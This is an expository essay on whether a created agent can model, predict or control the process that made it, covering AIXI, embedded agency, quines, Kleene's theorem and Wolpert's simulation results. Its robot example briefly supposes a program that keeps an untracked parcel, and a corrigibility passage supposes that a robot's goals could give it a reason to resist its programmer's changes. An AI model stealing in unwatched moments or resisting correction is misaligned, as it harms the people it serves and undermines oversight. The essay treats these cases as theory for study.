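# How far a created agent can model and control the process that made it

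## What a created agent is, and what it can ask about its own making

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations, keeps some internal state and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs and people are both agents. Every agent we know of has an origin. Programmers write chess programs, while natural selection, parents and schooling produce people. Most theories of rational choice take an agent's beliefs and goals as given and describe what it should do next. A smaller literature in computability theory, logic, probability and decision theory covers what an agent can know, conclude or do about whatever produced it.

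The *creating process* is whatever produced an agent and set its program, beliefs or goals. It need not have a mind. For example, *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) names genetic and cultural processes as possible sources of a person's initial beliefs. A *maker* is a creating process that is itself an agent, such as a programmer or a program that writes other programs. The *product* is the agent that the process creates. An agent can be both product and maker, as when a program that rewrites itself is the product of its last version and the maker of its next. A *self-model* is the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent.

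### A robot that can read the file on its own making

A programmer builds a delivery robot. She writes two candidate programs and runs each in a simulation where the robot carries a valuable parcel that nobody is tracking. One delivers the parcel and the other keeps it, so she installs the one that delivers. She must also give the robot initial beliefs about two doors on the short route to its first address. She knows nothing about the doors, so she tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the robot will believe that each door is unlocked with probability 2/3, and if tails, with probability 1/3. It lands heads. She records the code, the test results and the toss in a file that the robot can read. The toss adapts an example by Wei Dai, retold in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, in which a programmer's coin flip decides whether a robot believes that coins land a given way with probability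 2/3 or 1/3.

The robot's program is a finite list of instructions that determines what the robot does for every input and memory state. The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table that gives what to write, where to move and which state to enter next for each symbol and internal state. A universal Turing machine can read the table of any other Turing machine as input and imitate it, so results about what programs can and cannot do hold for the robot whatever its hardware.

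A created agent's initial beliefs form its *prior*. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson's later blog post on his 2006 argument, sets out the usual model. The model lists the possible states of the world, each detailed enough to settle every question of interest, and the prior assigns each state a probability. A piece of information is a set of states, and learning it means learning that the true state is in that set. The agent then *conditions* on the information by dropping the states outside the set and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, using the rule P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

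The robot considers four possible states of the two doors. If it treats the doors as independent, both are unlocked with probability 4/9, exactly one with probability 4/9, and neither with probability 1/9. A caretaker then radios that at least one door is unlocked. This rules out the last case and raises the probability that both are unlocked from 4/9 to 4/9 ÷ 8/9, or 1/2. If the programmer's coin had landed tails, the same message and the same rule would have raised the robot's probability that both are unlocked from 1/9 to only 1/5.

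In the model, each outcome has a number, its *utility*, and the agent acts on its beliefs by choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose that the short route saves ten minutes if both doors are unlocked and wastes five otherwise, and that utility is minutes saved. If the robot gives the doors a 1/2 chance of both being unlocked, the short route saves 2.5 minutes on average, so the robot takes it. A robot made on tails puts the chance at 1/5, so the short route wastes 2 minutes on average and it takes the long one. Both robots follow the standard rules correctly on identical information, and they choose differently only because of the programmer's coin toss.

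### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The most thoroughly studied ideal agent has no such file, because its theory gives it no origin. This is AIXI, which Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proposed in 2000 under the name AIξ. It is a definition of a maximally intelligent agent that ignores the cost of computing. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give it, AIXI chooses its action at step k, with m the last step, by the rule

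$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, and each q is a program for it that represents one possible environment. The last sum includes every q that outputs exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration when given the actions a. Each q has weight 2 to the power minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is AIXI's prior, and it favours simple environments. The bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima on the left compute expected utility with planning, by averaging over what the environment may send back and choosing the best action at each step.

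Every candidate environment q takes the agent's actions as input from outside. The candidate environments are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) depicts the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. They share two tapes, one for each direction, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Both work tapes are empty when the first cycle starts. The diagram includes nothing that produced the agent, so the agent has nothing to find out about its own making.

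In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, because nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player. They also caution that people usually assume without proof that AIXI breaks down if one simply has it predict its own actions too. Their results for such a variant are mixed.

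Demski and Garrabrant use the video game too. Their Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*, for which they list four features: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. They add that these features are connected. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts. The delivery robot has all four features. Its memory is a chip in the same building as the programmer's file, and anyone with the right cable can rewrite the chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) emphasizes that real agents are vulnerable in this way,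 since they depend on their environment for resources and it can spy on, manipulate or damage them.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines embedding exactly and illustrates it with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its neighbours and its own current colour. The grid can simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can run any program. An agent in the grid is a finite patch of cells, some serving as input, some as internal state and some as output, and all its computation consists of the grid's rule updating those cells. The patch can never outgrow the grid, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, an engineer can in principle keep enlarging the agent until it outgrows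 its environment. By extension, the process that created the agent is an earlier part of the same grid's history.

An agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, because it is part of that environment, and the self-model would then be as big as the whole agent. Demski and Garrabrant conclude, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This looks right as an argument against storing a part-for-part replica alongside everything else the agent needs. It is less clear that the argument rules out a shorter description from which the agent could recover the whole, since some programs can print their own complete text. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows for another exception. An agent smaller than the world might have the right model of it, including the true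 physics and the exact starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in placing the agent inside its environment. In the most extreme of their 2012 models, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that so few assumptions can yield a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection, which matters more for an inquiry into origins. They object that the approach defines an agent's intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. The approach therefore still assumes a view from outside, held by the designer instead of the agent.

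An embedded agent may also share its world with other products of the same process. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) list a "shared creation process" as one reason agents behave alike, citing AI systems built on the same base model and organisms that share genes. If the programmer installed the same code in a second robot, what the first robot learns about its own behaviour is evidence about how the second behaves.

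### Five things to do with an origin

With its file open, the robot might attempt any of the following.

- *Describe* its origin: hold a true account of what the programmer did, including the code she wrote and the toss she made.
- *Predict* it: say what she will do next, or what she would have done in circumstances that never arose.
- *Prove it sound*: establish that the methods of reasoning she built in never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
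- *Correct* for its errors: change the beliefs or goals that her mistakes left behind.
- *Control* it: choose now in a way that bears on what she chose then.

Being able to do one of these tasks can help an agent do the others, but doesn't guarantee that it can. Suppose the robot can recite the file and its own source code word for word. On Friday the programmer will decide whether to replace its software. She first asks the robot to forecast her decision, intending to do the opposite of whatever it says. No forecast it gives her can come true, however complete its description is. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem with a map of an unfinished road, where the construction crew sees the map and deliberately builds the road differently. The robot can also predict what the programmer will do without being able to describe her process. If she has issued new software on the first Monday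 of every month for two years, the robot can forecast the next issue even if it knows nothing about how she works.

Neither achievement shows that the agent is reliable. The robot can describe the coin toss perfectly and predict which prior the same procedure would give a sibling on heads or on tails, but this same knowledge shows that the procedure had nothing to do with doors. The code raises a separate difficulty. Even if the programmer made no mistakes in the robot's rules of inference, the robot would have to use those rules to prove it. If the rules had been faulty, the robot might still have seemed to prove them correct.

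A created agent can sometimes correct a flaw in itself even when it can't prove that its design is good. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* imagines a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers could arrange those beliefs so that the robot repairs itself when it sees evidence of the change, if the damage is not too great. The robot has to learn that a ray hit a particular memory cell, but it doesn't need to prove that the rest of its design is good. The delivery robot knows exactly what was wrong with the way it got the figure 2/3, but it has no undamaged original to restore. It could move to 1/2, midway between the two priors that the coin might have picked, but the laws of probability don't require it to move at all. Whether some further principle should require this is the question behind Hanson's condition of pre-rationality, which ties a prior to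 beliefs about where that prior came from.

Skill at prediction does not correct a bad prior either. In *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, abramdemski describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its optimism by mashing the number pad, on a scale that runs at least from −100 to +100. The AI learns to predict the world accurately and knows how it got the setting, but the setting still biases its beliefs about everything it has not yet learned.

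Control differs most from the other tasks. The coin toss did not depend on anything about the robot, and nothing the robot does now affects it. The parcel test did depend on the robot's code, because the programmer chose that code for what it did in the simulation. When the robot one day holds a real parcel that nobody is tracking, the program that decides what to do will be the one she watched decide before, and she would not have installed it if it kept parcels. Decision theorists disagree about whether to call this control. Demski and Garrabrant describe considerations on both sides. A powerful predictor can steer an agent by selecting what to tell it, but the agent determines how it would respond to each thing it might hear. Whatever one calls it, the link between how the robot decides and what the programmer chose holds even if the robot has never opened the file, whereas even the most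 exact description of the coin toss gives the robot no influence over it.

### Acting before the answers are in

The robot has parcels to deliver and may have to act before it finishes any of the five tasks. One way to do so is to act on the assumption that its self-model is incomplete and that the process that made it may have been faulty. *Practical humility* is a working label for this approach, not an established term. It covers three habits.

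One is for the agent to stay uncertain about what it will choose. While the robot is still deciding between the short route and the long one, it gives each a probability below 1. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a mechanical way to enforce this, *epsilon-exploration*, in which an agent takes every available action with some small probability. In one version, an agent that becomes too sure of its next action takes a different one.

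Another habit is to correct an inherited prior. A robot with this habit treats the 2/3 as open to revision in light of the file, even before it has tried a door.

The last habit is openness to correction by others. The robot lets the programmer change its software even when its current goals give it a reason to resist, for instance because the new version might deliver fewer parcels. Researchers call the problem of building such an agent *corrigibility*. A robot can have one of the three habits without another. For example, it could accept every edit the programmer makes and still be certain, each time, of what it was about to do.

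## Whether an agent can contain a complete description of itself and its maker

The delivery robot's file holds its code, its test results and the record of a coin toss. A complete account of how the robot was made would cover much more, including the robot itself. Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head suggests that the robot couldn't contain such an account. The reasoning behind the remark has four premises.

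1. The robot is part of the world, so a complete model of the world contains a complete model of the robot.
2. The robot keeps its model of the world in its memory, so a complete model of the robot contains a complete model of that model.
3. A model can contain something only by storing a separate copy of it, and every copy takes up space.
4. The robot's memory is finite.

The first two premises imply an endless series of models, each contained in the one before. If each model needs its own space, no finite memory can hold them all.

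A complete description doesn't have to contain a copy of the thing it describes, because it can give a rule for producing that thing instead. For example, the six-word phrase "a million sevens in a row" completely describes a string of a million digits. The rule can also produce the description itself.

One version of the objection holds, because the robot can't use part of its memory to keep a complete, constantly updated copy of the whole. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and any smaller part of it has fewer, so no part can have a different state for each state of the whole. Describing the robot's program is easier because the program is fixed text.

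### A program that prints its own text

A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that outputs its own source code. The obvious way to write one is a command to print some text in quotation marks. This runs straight into the size objection, since the quoted text would have to include the whole program, quotation and all. An English instruction gets round the problem:

> Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

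Anyone who obeys this prints the instruction itself. The same idea works in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for a two-line program as text under the name `s`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` for a single per cent sign, and `%r` for a gap that Python fills with quoted text. The program's second line fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself and prints the result. The printout starts with `s = ` and the quoted template, which together match the program's first line. The rest is a line break and `print(s % s)`, which is the program's second line.

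A self-printing program, or quine, stores a template with a gap where the template's own text would go, and fills the gap with that same stored text, so the template never contains itself. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) divides such a program into two halves, Alice and Bob, that essentially print each other. In the Python program, the first line holds the text of the second, and the second rebuilds the first. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) derives the existence of quines from a general theorem, and notes that writing one by hand means carrying out the steps of the theorem's proof.

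### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene published that theorem in 1938. Number all programs, and write φₑ(x) for the output of program number e on input x. Let Q be any computation that takes two inputs. Kleene proved that there is a program e for which

$$\varphi_e(x) = Q(x, e)$$

for every x on which Q(x, e) gives an answer. In other words, for any job that uses an input and a program's text, some program does that job with its own text. A quine is the case where Q ignores x and outputs e.

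The proof in Fenner (2024), *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, is short.

1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program: "On input x, run M on the text of M and call the result r. Then carry out Q on x and r." F only writes this text out. It doesn't run M, so it always finishes.
2. Run F on its own text, and call the output R.
3. R is therefore the program "On input x, run F on the text of F and call the result r. Then carry out Q on x and r."
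4. Running F on the text of F produces R, as in step 2. So r is the text of R, and R carries out Q on x and its own text.

Fenner points out that no program starts with its own description in memory. R computes its description at the start of its run, and needs room for the result but not for another description inside it.

The theorem holds in a very wide range of programming languages. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) names two requirements: a program must be able to insert fixed data into the text of another program, and it must be possible to write an interpreter for the language in the language itself. Turing machines meet both, so the theorem gives them a way to call themselves. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that this ability is not immediately evident, because a Turing machine has no built-in command for it.

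### A machine that builds machines

A quine outputs text, but in the late 1940s John von Neumann wanted a machine that builds another machine. He described one in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. It floats in a reservoir with a large supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. Automaton A builds whatever machine an instruction describes, and automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, first has A build the machine, then has B copy the instruction and put the copy into the new machine, and finally releases the new machine.

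The three together form a machine, D. Inserting an instruction that describes D into D makes a larger machine, E. E builds another D, copies the instruction into it, and so produces another E.

The instruction describes D but not itself, so the machine must copy the instruction as well as carry it out, as *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains. Von Neumann saw no vicious circle, because D is complete before anyone writes its description, and attaching the description does not change D. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert calls von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one and finds it hard to imagine that von Neumann did not know Kleene's. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes an implementation on a grid of cells, where von Neumann later moved the problem.

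Each new E carries a complete description of its maker's design, because it holds the instruction for D and its maker was a D with that instruction inserted. The description leaves out the maker's history, such as where in the reservoir it found its parts. A maker also does not have to be more complicated than what it makes. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He never defined complication precisely, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, so this part of his account is a conjecture.

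### A robot that holds its builder's code

Unlike E, a delivery robot differs from its maker. Suppose the programmer hands her job to a second program, the builder, which writes the robot's code, tests it with a simulated parcel and outputs the code if the parcel arrives. The robot is meant to contain both its own code and the builder's. The builder must contain the robot's code because it writes that code. Each program's text has to contain the other's, so the size objection seems twice as strong.

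Fenner's notes also include a *double recursion theorem*, recast from work by the logician Raymond Smullyan, that covers this case. For any two tasks, there are two programs that each perform their own task with both programs' texts available. The construction uses two text-writing programs, G and H, which each take a pair of program texts, M and N. G writes a program that runs M and N on that same pair, keeps the two results, and then performs the robot's task with them. H writes a program that starts in the same way and then performs the builder's task. If M is G and N is H, G's output is the robot and H's output is the builder. Each of them starts by running G and H on the pair, which produces the texts of both the robot and the builder. This opening stage always finishes because G and H only write text.

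If the builder tosses a coin to set the robot's beliefs about doors, the builder's code alone does not determine which robot it outputs. The robot also needs a record of the toss. With that record, it can rerun the builder on heads to get itself, or on tails to get the other robot, which the programmer never installed.

The robot can be surer of its own code than of its builder's. One of Fenner's examples is a program that accepts its own text and rejects every other. A robot with this ability can check unaided whether the code in its file is its own. It can't check the builder's code this way, because someone could type out the robot's program by hand. The resulting robot would recover the same builder's text and be wrong about its own origin. To know that the text describes its actual maker, the robot needs outside evidence, such as the programmer's records.

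### Simulating the world that contains the simulator

Wolpert goes beyond programs to the state of an entire universe. His paper, which the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published in 2025, concerns the *simulation hypothesis*, the idea that our universe is a simulation on someone's computer. He divides a universe V into a computer N and its surroundings W, and lets time pass in steps. A function g gives the state of both at time t from their states at the start:

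$$g(t, w_0, n_0) = (w_t, n_t)$$

Wolpert works with two assumptions but does not claim that our universe satisfies either. Under the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, g is computable, so a Turing machine could calculate any later state of the universe from its first. Under the *reverse physical Church–Turing thesis*, the universe contains a computer that can run any Turing machine, in the sense that for each one there is some starting state of the universe from which the computer would produce that machine's output. Nobody in the universe has to be able to bring that state about.

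The *simulation lemma* states that if the reverse thesis holds in V and the physical thesis holds in another universe V′, then V can simulate V′. This follows because some Turing machine computes the evolution of V′, and the computer in V can run any Turing machine. Simulating V′ here means that the computer calculates the exact state of V′ at a chosen time, holds that state in memory, and then stops.

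A computer that simulates its own universe faces an extra difficulty because it needs its own starting state as an input. That state includes the simulation program, which can't be settled until the starting state is. The program must therefore satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides, and which at first sight may have no solution.

Let Q be the computation that takes the surroundings w₀ and a program n and outputs g(Δt, w₀, n), the state of the universe after a fixed time Δt if its computer starts with n. By Kleene's theorem, some program n* outputs g(Δt, w₀, n*) when it receives w₀. A computer loaded with n* therefore calculates the state of its own universe at Δt. This result, the *self-simulation lemma*, needs a slightly stronger reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with only the program and takes in the data from its surroundings. One program then works for every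 possible w₀, and an algorithm can find it. Wolpert illustrates the lemma with a laptop whose owner enters the complete state of everything around it, including the owner, then isolates the laptop and lets it run.

Wolpert proves that the computer can finish describing the universe at Δt only after Δt. Suppose it finished at Δt or earlier. It keeps its result once it stops, so at Δt its memory would hold a description of the whole universe at Δt, including the memory itself. In Wolpert's coding, a description of the memory and its surroundings is longer than a description of the memory alone, so the memory's contents would have to be longer than themselves. The size objection is therefore right that a computer cannot hold a complete description of its universe at the present moment, though it can hold one of an earlier moment.

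The delay also explains how the simulation avoids the regress. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer copies w₀ and then only counts steps until Δt. Its own state at that moment is easy to write down. It then calculates the state of its surroundings at Δt and adds the result. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, but it satisfies the lemma. The example shows that the lemma doesn't require the infinite series of copies, each inside a computer inside the last, that Wolpert elsewhere says self-simulation involves, because the computer is not yet simulating anything during the period it will describe.

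### Universes that simulate each other

If both assumptions hold in two universes, the simulation lemma applies in both directions. It is therefore mathematically possible for a universe that runs on a computer in another universe to simulate the universe that runs it. Wolpert's result contradicts the premise, used by some critics of the simulation hypothesis, that every level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above, so that the chain ends somewhere. If the programmer's computer ran the robot's whole world, a computer in the robot's world could be powerful enough to simulate hers.

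A closed loop requires more than the ability of each system to simulate the other. Both simulations must run at once, and each must be accurate about the other, so the two programs must fit together, as the robot's and the builder's do. Wolpert describes such loops as a possibility, and *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it*, Mapping Ignorance's short summary of his paper, lists them among its open questions.

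### What the lemmas assume

These results establish only mathematical possibility. Wolpert allows universes with any laws of physics and does not ask whether ours permits such a computer. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) uses the link between information and energy, together with astrophysical data, to argue that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. The two papers do not conflict, because a simulation can be free of contradiction and still need more energy than anyone could supply.

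Memory is a more serious limitation for embedded agents. In Wolpert's model, the surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states, but the computer can extend its memory as often as it needs. Unlike an embedded agent, it can therefore outgrow the rest of its universe. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, similarly describes von Neumann's reservoir as an infinite lake with an unlimited supply of every part. A delivery robot with a fixed memory chip can store two program texts but not a simulation of the building it works in.

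The computer also needs w₀, the complete state of its surroundings at the start. Wolpert lets the surroundings supply it and does not explain how anyone would measure it. For the robot, w₀ would include the state of the programmer's brain.

An agent may not have access even to its own program text. Kleene's theorem guarantees that for any task there is a program that performs it with its own text available, but not that a program already in use can find its text. The programmer has to build the robot so that it can get its text, or give it the file. Zhang and colleagues make this point about large language models. They regard complete self-access as necessary for fully autonomous self-improvement, and they find no evidence that current models have it. They present this as a judgement about how engineers build the models, and say that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

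### Holding a description and running it

A robot with both texts in memory must still work out what the programs do. The simplest way is to run them, but this can fail even with unlimited memory. In one of Fenner's exercises for students, a program obtains its own text and then runs itself on the same input. It never finishes, because each run starts another. Another of his programs computes the factorial of n by running itself on n − 1 and multiplying the result by n. It finishes because the input shrinks to 0, where the program outputs 1 without running itself again.

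The robot could fail to finish for the same reason as the program that never finishes. Suppose the robot recovers its own code at every startup by rerunning the builder, and the builder tests the robot in simulation before it outputs anything. The simulated robot starts up and runs the builder, which simulates another robot, and no test ever ends. The construction with G and H avoids this because the robot assembles both texts without running either program.

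A run that finishes may still finish too late to be useful. The robot can take as long as it likes to learn what the builder would have done on tails, but to forecast what the builder will output on Friday, it has to finish before Friday, perhaps on a slower machine than the builder's. Wolpert's proof of delay rules out early answers only when they describe the entire universe, including the computer's memory, so a computer might still calculate the state of two doors ahead of time. Wolpert's separate theory of inference devices limits prediction however fast the predictor is.

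The robot might analyse the builder's text to save the time of running it, but *Rice's theorem* limits what any such analysis can determine. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as whether a builder ever outputs a certain dangerous robot. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

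Rice's theorem follows from Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program's behavior has a certain property. Choose one program that has the property and one that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program R that obtains its own text and runs the algorithm on it. If the algorithm outputs that R has the property, R then behaves like the program that lacks it. Otherwise, R behaves like the program that has it. In both cases, the algorithm is wrong about R.

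Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself, or whether it can simulate another universe that can simulate it in return. Fenner proves that no algorithm can turn every program into the shortest one that does the same thing, so a robot that knows its own code has no general method for finding the shortest equivalent.

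Wolpert also concludes that we can never be sure we don't live in a universe that simulates itself accurately up to some future time and then no longer can. This is harder to accept, because undecidability rules out a single method that works for every case, but the answer in a particular case may still be provable. The robot can always find out what the builder outputs in its first million steps by running it for that many steps. If the builder is a short program whose only input is one coin toss, and it stops on both heads and tails, the robot can run it on each and learn every possible output.

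## Limits on prediction between an agent and its maker

The delivery robot can learn about its builder by running the builder's code, because nothing the robot concludes can change what the builder did. But a programmer who hears the robot's forecast before she decides can change her decision in response, which is why no forecast of her Friday decision about the robot's software could come true.

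### A lamp that does the opposite

A robot must announce at 11 a.m. whether a lamp will be on at noon, and it has to say either "on" or "off". A microphone carries the announcement to the lamp's switch, which turns the lamp off if the robot says "on" and on if it says "off", so either announcement will be wrong.

The proof is a *diagonal argument*, which constructs a system that consults a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. Program R in the proof of Rice's theorem works the same way. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the argument to an equation. Let P be the prediction and A the outcome, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A. If the prediction reaches a mechanism that always reverses it, then A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which has no solution however much the predictor knows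 about the mechanism.

A device that defeats the predictions it receives about its own behavior is easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives "red". Any system that computes a two-valued function can do this, even in a deterministic universe.

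### What the lamp argument assumes

The argument relies on four assumptions: the announcement reaches the switch in time, the switch reverses it, the robot has to give one of two answers, and the robot has to answer at a set time.

The robot can correctly predict the lamp's state if that prediction never reaches the switch. Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor that falls back on a default answer when it can't find a correct one. If the robot's default is "off", the lamp will be on at noon. Anyone who knows the default, including the robot, can work this out. The robot could write "on" in a sealed note and be right, but announcing "on" would turn the lamp off.

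If the switch copies the announcement instead of reversing it, whichever answer the robot announces will come true. If a timer controls the lamp and the microphone has no effect, predicting the lamp is an ordinary forecasting problem.

A robot that is allowed to stay silent can avoid a false announcement only by making none. Letting it announce a probability can help if the lamp's chance of coming on changes gradually with the announced probability. For example, if the lamp comes on with probability 1 − p when the robot announces p, then an announcement of 1/2 is correct.

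If the robot has no deadline for its prediction, it can wait until the switch can no longer react. Several philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s therefore treated the puzzle as a race between two calculators. Rummens and Cuypers reply that waiting until the other system has run out of time hardly counts as predicting it. Speed matters more in Michael Scriven's 1965 version, where the predictor announces nothing and the other system works out the prediction from the same information. The programmer could work out the robot's prediction by running a copy of its code and then do the opposite, provided the copy finishes before she has to decide.

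The lamp seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intellect that knew the laws of nature and the position of every particle could foresee everything. Rummens and Cuypers resolve this by distinguishing *external* predictability, for an observer outside the universe, from *embedded* predictability, for a part of it. Determinism guarantees only the external kind. The programmer was an external observer when she tested the robot in simulation, because her predictions could not affect the simulated world. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) objects that the puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. It is right about external observers, but the robot still has no correct announcement to make.

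Ismael explains the apparent conflict differently. In a Newtonian universe, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete, since an unlisted object might arrive and interfere. A predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without being able to establish that it had them all. This is a good reason to doubt that any such predictor could have the complete knowledge Laplace imagined. The lamp argument doesn't depend on this limit, though, because the robot fails even if it knows everything relevant about the lamp.

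### Popper, MacKay and Breuer

In 1950 Karl Popper gave three arguments that a predictor can't fully predict its own future. Two of them are that it can't describe its own act of describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself. Programs that reconstruct their own text weaken both, although a machine still can't store its complete present state in one part of its memory. Popper's remaining argument uses Gödel's work on questions that a formal system can't settle about itself. He argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could have the computer print an error message in response to any mathematical question, and the computer could then easily predict that response.

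From 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay argued that a prediction of a person's choice may be correct while the predictor keeps it private, but can cease to hold once the person believes it. He assumed that a person's beliefs are part of the physical state of their brain. If a scientist predicts your choice from a complete description of your brain and you come to believe the prediction, your brain changes and the description no longer fits it.

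A scientist can sometimes allow for the effect that learning a prediction has on its subject. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, rejects an earlier claim that this is impossible, pointing out that engineers do it routinely in adaptive control. Suppose a robot will be 20 minutes late if it expects to be on time, and makes up one minute for every three minutes of lateness it expects. If its programmer tells it that it will be 15 minutes late, it makes up 5 minutes and arrives 15 minutes late. Her forecast is a *fixed point* because it is still correct after the robot responds to it. MacKay replied that the adjusted prediction is correct only if the subject believes it. A robot that ignored the forecast would arrive 20 minutes late, so it would not have been wrong to disbelieve it.

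Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem involves no announcement, and it covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) sets out the theorem's premises.

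1. The observer is part of the system, so every state of the whole system includes a state of the observer.
2. A measurement links states of the system to states of the observer. The observer can therefore tell two states of the system apart only if its own state differs between them.
3. At least two states of the whole system include the same state of the observer.

The observer therefore can't distinguish the two states in premise 3. For example, if two possible buildings differ only in one brick behind a wall, and a robot's hardware and memory are the same in both, the robot can't tell which building it is in. The earlier argument about n bits of memory reached a similar result by counting. Counting doesn't work for infinite systems, because an infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a part of itself, but premise 3 applies to both finite and infinite systems.

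Breuer's theorem limits what an observer can tell at one moment, so the robot may find out about the brick later. It does not limit observers outside the system. *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* questions whether, in the quantum case, Breuer can obtain the observer's state by averaging over the rest of the system, since this may be wrong when the observer and the rest are entangled.

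### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert brought prediction, observation, memory and control under one definition. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, each covering all of space and time. An agent in the universe is part of every history that contains it, so the question it considers and the answer it gives are both features of the history. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U:

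- The *setup function* X gives the device's initial configuration in each history, including the question it considers.
- The *conclusion function* Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be any feature of the world that can take at least two values, such as whether a door is unlocked. A device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, for every history u with X(u) = x,

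$$Y(u) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a minimal example with three histories, in which Γ could be the state of a door.

| History | Robot's setup | Robot's answer | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | unlocked |
| b | 2 | no | unlocked |
| c | 1 | no | locked |

Setup 1 correctly answers "Is the door unlocked?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 correctly answers "Is the door locked?", but only because the door is never locked when the robot has that setup. Wolpert's definition counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes weak inference a poor definition of knowledge, but it strengthens the impossibility theorems, since a device that can't meet this easy standard can't meet a stricter one.

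### A question every device gets wrong

For every device, there is some function that it can't infer. The proof uses the device's own answer. Suppose the robot has a light that comes on when it answers yes and stays off when it answers no, whatever the question. If someone asks, "Will the light be on?", either answer will be correct. If someone asks, "Will the light be off?", "yes" turns the light on and "no" leaves it off, so the robot is wrong either way. To infer the state of the light, the robot would have to answer both questions correctly, which it can't do. The problem comes from the way the question refers to the answer, since the light doesn't reverse anything as the lamp's switch does.

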